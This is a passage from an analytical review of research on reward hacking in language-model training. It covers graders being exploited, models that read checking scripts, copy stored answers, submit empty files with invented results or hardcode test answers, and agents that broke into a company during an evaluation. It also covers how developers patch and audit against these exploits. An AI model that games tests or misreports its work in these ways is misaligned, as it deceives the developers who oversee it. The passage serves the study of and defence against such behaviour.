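SimHack does not model what a policy knows or intends, so its accuracy suggests that trial and error is enough to explain when hacking took over in these runs. This evidence is only suggestive because the rules were fitted to real runs. If the models had been reasoning about the tests, the rules would have reflected some of the effect.

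Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orders for the same problems. In real training runs with these orders, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. The grader had the same flaw throughout, so a delay in hacking doesn't show that a grader has become harder to exploit.

### Rewording the answers

If a grader gives a trained policy high scores, an investigator can alter one feature of the answers and measure how much the score falls. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this with *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a small policy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. With a grader called Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never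 exceeded 3% to 4%.

They then had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the maths. If the policy had learned to reason better, rewording should have made no difference.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

The share of the gain that disappeared was

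$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

Nearly half of the policy's gain therefore came from its writing style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it did not necessarily come from better reasoning, since accuracy had hardly improved. The grader may also have favoured solutions with long or elaborate mathematics.

Rewording might lower any solution's score, and the researchers did not report how it affected the scores of the untrained policy's solutions, which would have served as a control. The effect is probably small, because rewording ordinary solutions lowered the reward by only 0.02 on average in a separate test with a larger version of the grader.

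Rewording an answer shows which feature inflates its score, but not how the policy came to have that feature. Removing a style would lower the score by the same amount whether the style had spread by trial and error or the policy had chosen it deliberately.

### An informed attacker against the same graders

Tiwari and colleagues also built a truly informed attacker, which used the grader's internal calculations to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the score of a faulty solution. Against the small Skywork grader, the tokens it found raised the average reward of eight new faulty solutions from 0.305 to 0.924.

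The attack failed against the grader Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and the average reward on new solutions fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Yet ordinary reinforcement learning defeated this grader within 100 steps. The policy learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Its reward reached 1.0 and its accuracy dropped to zero.

The researchers scored each solution by its worst step. The attacker could only add tokens to a faulty solution, so the faulty step usually kept the score low. The policy could leave out the solution and give an answer with no mathematical claims, which therefore contained no mistakes. A simulated adversary can thus miss a grader's weakest point if it has fewer options than the policy. The test used only eight solutions for each grader, but the contrast with the training run is too large for sample size to explain.

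The empty answer is also hard to classify as an extreme value. Solutions often begin with this sentence, and it was unusual only because nothing followed it.

### Two models from the same base

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Thaman varied the model instead of the grader. He gave 13 models, released in 2024 and 2025, long tasks in a sandbox where they could run programs and read files. The tasks could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. One model, told to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, found the folder where the benchmark stored the answers and copied them. Another had to train a classifier. It read the script that would check its submission, found that the script never loaded the classifier, and submitted an empty file in its place, along with invented results.

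The share of runs with such an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. The two have the same architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the base model.

This makes it plausible that reinforcement learning increases reward hacking, but R1-Zero was also trained without the example answers that V3 received. Those examples may have taught V3 to do tasks the way people expect, in which case their absence explains part of the gap. R1-Zero also tends to reason at length, which could help it find shortcuts even if it is no more likely to use the ones it finds.

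A cleaner experiment would compare four copies of the base model: one trained on examples, one trained with reinforcement learning, one trained with both and one with neither. It would also have to vary the grader used in training to show whether reinforcement learning itself causes the tendency or only reinforcement learning with a flawed grader.

Thaman describes the comparison as observational and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models show the same pattern, with higher rates in models trained more heavily by reinforcement learning. Those models differ from each other in many more ways, so including them broadens the evidence but does little to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

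The breakdown by task type may be unreliable. V3's reported rates for the four types were between 0.4% and 0.8%, but with the stated sample sizes, even one exploit would have been more than 1% of the runs of any type. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the overall gap.

### Hardened environments and harder tasks

Thaman also changed the environment and kept the models the same. He removed unnecessary files, varied the intermediate outputs, checked individual steps and protected the grading code. With all four measures in place, the exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate only fell from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models had not depended on these shortcuts to complete the tasks.

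| Measure | Exploit rate | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Fewer accessible files | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Varied intermediate outputs | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Protected grading | 3.8% | 2.7 |
| Step checks | 4.4% | 2.1 |
| All four | 0.8% | 5.7 |

The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the original exploit rate, because some failures need several conditions at once, as with the dyed tomatoes. Copying stored answers works only if the model can read the file and the grader accepts answers without the intermediate work, so either blocking access to the file or checking the intermediate work can stop it.

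The models had already finished training and were not trained further in the hardened environments. The result therefore shows how many known shortcuts the measures closed, but not whether models would find new ones if they trained there.

In another comparison, Thaman made the tasks harder by adding data and checks and tightening the limits on time and memory. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be.

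Harder problems also led to more hacking in the experiments with maths judges, but there it was because each accepted trick had more influence on training. Thaman's models were no longer being trained, so the harder tasks must have changed how the models acted on tendencies they already had. They may have taken shortcuts because doing the tasks properly required more work. They may also have had more time to find shortcuts, and the extra decoy files in the harder versions could have offered new ones.

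### What policies learn about the grader

The model that read its checking script seems to have worked out what the script would accept. In Thaman's experiments, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by saying that the shortcut was more efficient. But these justifications may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs that a model had learned about its grader before hacking became common. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using tests with three known flaws. For example, a program could pass by returning an object whose equality check always returns true. They gave the model the problems but not the tests.

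At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model the same set of finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit them. Two other language models scored the replies. The model's ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the test results at step 47 and its ability to explain an exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, with at least a quarter of solutions exploiting the tests, began only at step 164.

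These answers also helped to predict later hacking. Among versions of the model that were hacking less than 5% of the time, those with high scores on all three questions reached an average hacking rate of 37% within 20 steps, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

The questions may have prompted reasoning that the model would not otherwise have done. To address this, Beigi and colleagues examined the model's internal activity just before it answered and found directions that corresponded to each of the three abilities. When they removed these directions, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while the model's accuracy on programming problems without the flawed tests fell only from 61% to 59%.

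The knowledge therefore seems to contribute to hacking, not just accompany it. But removing it also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the tests and increased ordinary failures, so the same internal directions may also help a model pass tests honestly.

### Whether knowledge of the grader makes a policy an adversary

Another part of the same study shows that knowing how to exploit a grader is not the same as doing so. At step 180, when the model was hacking about 40% of the time, the researchers began to reward a copy of it with accurate tests. Hacking fell to 3%, but the copy could still explain the exploits about as well as before. By that measure alone it would have looked just as adversarial as the original, though it had almost stopped exploiting anything. (It soon resumed when the flawed tests returned.)

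Nor is such knowledge necessary, since cuckoo lineages and Ofria's digital organisms are exploiters without it.

Knowledge of the grader could still change how a policy adapts. Trial and error can strengthen only what the policy already produces, but a policy that understood its grader could move directly to a flaw it had never exploited, including the one the grader misses most often. Exposure measured before training should then no longer predict which flaw the policy exploits first, unless the policy had this knowledge from the beginning and was already producing outputs that exploited the flaw.

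Researchers could test this by repeating the seeded-pattern experiment on larger models and checking whether those that can explain the judge's flaws depart from the exposure ranking. They could also give a trained model descriptions of graders with different flaws and see whether it switches to exploiting the largest flaw without further training. Thaman's agents could sometimes read their graders, but he did not vary the size of the flaws in this way. A model that consistently switched would be using information about the grader to select its exploits, which none of the policies trained against the maths judges appeared to do.

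## Reward hacking: closing a flaw and continuing to train

When Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that a policy had been exploiting, another soon replaced it. Those runs had a single fix, in place from the start. Developers more often fix flaws as they find them during training and then continue, so they need to know whether repeated fixes eventually stop the hacking.

### Turning each exploit into a rule

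In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory systems in which every successful exploit leads to a new rule. The model being trained writes plans for someone subject to the rules, such as an airline passenger who wants the cheapest fare. Thirty-two of the systems copy real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Twenty are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the other twenty put the same loopholes in fictional worlds, such as a magical academy.

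Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy reads the regulations, the scoring scheme and all the rules added so far, and writes six plans. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. A simulator, which is another language model, matches each plan to a list of possible actions, works out their consequences and calculates a score. The policy never sees the list or how the consequences are determined.
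3. A plan that breaks an added rule earns nothing. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group.
4. Training makes the better plans more probable, and a language model writes a new rule against each successful exploit.

The simulator stays frozen throughout. A new rule can therefore forbid a plan, but it can't change the scoring that made the plan attractive.

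Liu and colleagues compared this loop with three methods that don't train the policy. Each method could generate 60 plans per system. Best-of-n generated them all at once, with no added rules. Repeated prompting showed the policy the growing list of rules, and evolutionary search combined and altered the best plans. Recall is the share of the known loopholes that a method's plans exploited, according to a language-model judge.

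| Method | Real regulations | Invented institutions | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real regulations. Repeated prompting found fewer than best-of-n, so the added rules may have restrained a model that was given them but not trained. Reinforcement learning lost its advantage on the invented rules, where it tied with evolutionary search on the institutions and scored 8.5 points below best-of-n in the fictional worlds.

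### Why the advantage might depend on real regulations

Liu and colleagues explain that each invented system has one main planted loophole, so little is left to discover once a method has found it. Their figures support this only weakly. With reinforcement learning, the first five strategies discovered accounted for 97% of the final recall in the fictional worlds, but also for 93% on real regulations.

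The policy may also have learned about the real loopholes before the experiment. In the system based on American drug patents, the rules written to block the policy's exploits first matched a reform from 2003, then a court decision from 2013, and then bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the policy can retrace the history of a regulation, but a model trained on accounts of that history might well do the same. Earlier learning alone can't explain why reinforcement learning beat best-of-n, because both started from the same model, but the training may have helped to bring out what the model had already learned.

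The comparison is also sensitive to wording. Best-of-n found 44% of the loopholes in one invented set and 61% in the other, even though both sets contain the same loopholes. That difference is larger than any gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. A single broad plan can also match many loopholes. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten known ones, partly because it suggested comparing fuel surcharges and using only carry-on luggage. However, the judge agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, so simple misreading is unlikely to explain the results.

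The policy also did not seem to need to build up learning over many rounds. In three of the real systems, the researchers discarded the policy's training every three steps, and average recall fell only from 0.70 to 0.67. Penalties for moving away from the original policy had just as little effect, with average recall between 0.67 and 0.73.

### A hundred rounds of new rules

Liu and colleagues extended five of the runs on real regulations from 10 rounds to 100.

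| System | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |

The policy kept finding new loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans kept the original exploit but adapted to the wording of the rules against it. Liu and colleagues conclude that exploits and patches keep developing in response to each other.

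I think the table supports a weaker conclusion. The count of loopholes can only go up, and it doesn't show how much each one was worth. The best scores came in the first half of every run, and by the end hardly any plans passed. The new rules seem to have made the loopholes much less valuable, though the loopholes did not run out.

The zeros are hard to interpret, however. If all six plans in a round break a rule, they all earn nothing, and training provides no signal for changing the policy. The policy may therefore have stopped succeeding because it no longer received useful feedback, even if loopholes remained. The last round is also a small sample, since one success in six plans would give 17%.

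As with the buyer's tomatoes, the returning failures could have come from either an optimizer or an exploiter. There is some evidence that this policy worked by trial and error. When the researchers showed it two plans, it could not reliably predict which one the simulator would score higher.

### Retraining the grader

Developers can also respond to hacking by measuring the goal again. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the grader is a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. In each round of iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again.

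*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges, so "true quality" again means the gold model's score. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

In the first round, true quality (the gold score) collapsed once the policy was about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, and it fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences when each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

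More data could explain part of this improvement, since larger training sets also reduce overoptimization in a single round. The most successful method trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. But two other methods, one using only the latest comparisons and the other sampling from every round, kept the amount of data constant and still did much better than a single round. Fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers therefore seem to help even when the amount of data doesn't grow.

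Restarting each round from the original policy worked best. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true quality never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after prolonged training. Improving the grader may therefore not correct a policy that has already overoptimized.

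### New wording or a new measurement

The two studies repaired different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether repeated repair works. Suppose a grader gives longer answers higher scores, although people prefer short ones. The developers could forbid answers over 500 words, or collect new comparisons and retrain the grader. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that retraining succeeds completely.

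| Answer | True quality | Original score | Score with a 500-word limit | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 499 words | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 800 words | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

A policy that maximizes the original score writes 800 words. With the limit it writes 499, which is better, but it still exploits the grader's bias toward length. After retraining it writes 200, because extra length no longer raises the score. SocioHack's added rules work like the word limit, and iterated RLHF works like the retraining in the last column.

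Retraining the grader can still leave it wrong about answers that nobody has compared, because the new comparisons mostly cover the kinds of answers that the current policy writes. Retraining also requires a reliable measure of the goal. Wolf and colleagues had one because the gold model defined true quality. Human judges make mistakes, and a policy can exploit those mistakes however often the developers retrain the grader. In SocioHack, nobody measured during training whether a plan served the purpose of the regulations.

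The number of flaws matters too. If a grader has five flaws and each patch permanently closes one, hacking must stop after five patches. Regulations written in ordinary language may have far more loopholes than anyone can list, and a new rule can add another. Neither study varied the number of flaws, so their results can't show how much of the difference that number explains.

The two studies also used very different policies. SocioHack's had 30 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the RLHF study's, and kept its training from round to round. The RLHF study got its best results by resetting the policy, which removes whatever it has learned about exploiting earlier graders. When the RLHF study carried the policy over, as SocioHack does, repeated repair worked much less well there too.

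A cleaner experiment would use one policy and compare four conditions that combine the number of planted flaws (few or many) with the repair method (adding rules or retraining the grader). It would also have to treat the policy the same way between rounds in all four conditions.

### Repairs in large training runs

Developers of large models report similar problems, although they fix several things at once and rarely run controls. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models on a mix of coding and office tasks. In one family of tasks, CodeWorld, the policy had to add features to existing software. It sometimes found and used copies of the finished code in build folders, package archives or caches.

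In one early run, these leaked solutions featured in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. From these two figures, at most

$$\frac{12.33}{42.84} \approx 29\%$$

of attempts can have earned anything. The tasks were hard. In a preliminary test with another model, 83% of them had no success in eight attempts. A leaked solution was therefore often one of the few ways to earn a reward, much like the accepted tricks on hard maths problems.

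Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering. As with Thaman's hardened environments, only further training could show whether other exploits remain.

The researchers give clearer evidence about a different repair. On the office tasks, a lenient language-model grader penalized invalid tool calls too little, and rewards repeatedly collapsed. The researchers made the checks stricter, shortened the attempts and gave malformed calls a reward of zero. Training then stayed stable for the next 100 steps. This is encouraging, but it is hard to know which change worked because they made all three at once.

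Xiaomi's developers tried to find the flaws before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), their technical report, describes coding agents that installed a newer release of the software they were supposed to fix and copied the repair from it. The developers removed leftover files and later versions of the code, and blocked network access. They then had a separate "hack agent" search for remaining exploits, starting from known examples. It found many that the developers had not seen in training. They kept fixing what it found and rerunning it until it found no successful exploit in any environment.

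The developers also continued to audit attempts during training and gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final runs of both models, but with about 25,000 attempts per training step, even 1% would be 250 hacks per step. The figure also leaves out any hacks the auditors missed. Because the developers had also trained the models on examples of hacking and its correction, the low rate can't be credited to the hack agent alone.

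A search of this kind covers only the routes the searching agent thinks to try. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, not in training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

### Checking that a repair has worked

A report that no exploit was found means little unless it names the attacker. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models attack 49 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. A task counted as hackable if a patch could pass its tests while behaving differently from the known correct patch. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, could hack 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack an average of 57.8% of the same tasks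 over three runs. Developers who stopped when the older model found nothing more would have left many flaws unfixed.

Some of these patches may be legitimate alternatives, so Rajan also did a stricter count of only those that behaved differently on a case described in the bug report. The rates were lower, at 8.2% and 21.8%, but the newer attacker still succeeded more than twice as often.

Rajan then tried to repair eight of the hackable tasks. A language model wrote extra tests meant to catch each exploit, and a language-model judge assessed whether they would. The judge classified seven of the eight tasks as repaired. When Rajan ran the new tests on both the correct patch and the exploits, he found that only one task had been repaired.

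A new test can fail by accepting the exploit, which leaves the flaw open, or by rejecting the correct patch. In a second version of the experiment, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct patch. Rejecting correct patches could make hacking worse during training, because correct solutions would earn no reward while exploits that pass the test still would.

Across four versions of the repair process, Rajan could check 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked an exploit:

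| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Claims |
|---|---|
| It accepted the correct patch and rejected the exploit | 31 |
| It rejected the correct patch | 14 |
| It accepted both | 16 |

He also found a mistake of his own when he ran the tests. In the three later versions, the test writer received the wrong exploits because another run had overwritten the file that stored them. The comparison of seven claimed repairs with one real repair comes from the first version, which did not have this problem. The judge's error is large, although eight tasks is a small sample.

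Repairs can succeed when they are checked more carefully. Rajan later examined a public collection of training data and confirmed that the original tests had rewarded 324 wrong patches. For 290 of them, he obtained a new test that accepted the correct patch and rejected the wrong one.

Even a test that passes both checks blocks only the exploit it was written for. Engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro V2, another collection of programming tasks, and repaired or retired 480 of the 731 original tasks. Rajan's attacker could still hack 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of its patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests.

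A claimed repair therefore needs three checks. The grader must accept correct work, it must reject the known exploit, and hacking must stay low when training continues. Rajan's method covers the first two. The third is expensive because it requires another training run, but only this check shows whether the policy will find another exploit.

### Testing saved policies against earlier and later graders

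Continued training shows whether hacking returns, but not whether the policy has found new flaws or returned to old ones. A time-shift experiment could show this. Developers would save the policy and the grader after each round of repair, and then test every saved policy against every saved grader. For policy $i$ and grader $j$, they would measure

$$H(i,j) = \text{share of policy } i\text{'s answers that are wrong but that grader } j \text{ accepts}$$

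Three rounds would give nine pairings. The table shows invented results, in percent, for three possible patterns.

| Pattern | Each policy with its own grader (rounds 1, 2, 3) | Policy 1 with graders 1, 2, 3 | Policy 3 with graders 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs hold, but the policy finds new flaws | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 5, 5 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Old flaws reopen | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 5, 40 | 40, 5, 40 |
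| The grader gets closer to the goal | 40, 20, 8 | 40, 15, 5 | 30, 18, 8 |

Developers who tested each policy only with its own grader could not tell the first two patterns apart, but the two need different remedies. If old flaws reopen, the developers should keep earlier exploits in the grader's training data or test suite. If the policy keeps finding new flaws, that won't be enough, and they may need to measure the goal differently.

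Closed flaws may reopen in iterated RLHF, because a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons may no longer detect exploits from earlier rounds. This could be one reason why training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but the larger amount of data would explain the result equally well. Testing the first round's policy against the fourth round's reward models would help to distinguish these explanations.

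The same method could explain the zeros in SocioHack's long runs. If plans from round 100 passed under the rules from round 10, the policy could still write acceptable plans, and the stricter rules would account for its failures. If those plans failed under the earlier rules too, the policy would probably have deteriorated. Lahti had to distinguish between similar explanations for why weaverbirds on Hispaniola rejected fewer foreign eggs.

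Nobody appears to have published the full experiment for a training run. Liu and colleagues came closest, pooling plans from several methods and, over five rounds, repeatedly adding a rule against the most common surviving loophole. Plans from reinforcement learning survived longer than plans from evolutionary search. This tested stored exploits against later rules, but not whether later exploits would have worked under the earlier ones. The rules were also chosen from the pooled results, not from the training run that had produced the plans.

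This would take little extra compute, because each saved policy has to answer the test questions only once and every saved grader can then score the same answers. Four rounds like those in the RLHF study would need four sets of answers and sixteen sets of scores. Reward models may use different scales, so comparing how often each one scores the worse of two answers higher would be safer than comparing raw scores. The researchers would also need a measure of correctness that played no part in training, such as running code against hidden tests.

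Two controls would make the results easier to interpret, as similar controls do in experiments with bacteria and phages. The first is a policy trained for just as long against the original grader, which would show what changes without any repairs. The second is a series of graders retrained on new answers from the original policy, which would show whether a grader improves because its training data includes the current exploits or simply because it has more data.

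Measuring how a policy adapts to a new grader requires more training. Researchers could train the policies from the first and last rounds against a new grader and record how soon each begins to hack it. If the later policy is faster, it has learned something about finding flaws in general, beyond the flaws of the graders it was trained on.

Liu and colleagues have some evidence of such learning. Policies trained only on real regulations later found more loopholes in the invented systems than policies trained directly on those systems. The best was ahead by more than 15 percentage points. However, choosing the best of several saved policies exaggerates the advantage, and practice with real regulations may simply have made the policy better at writing plans.
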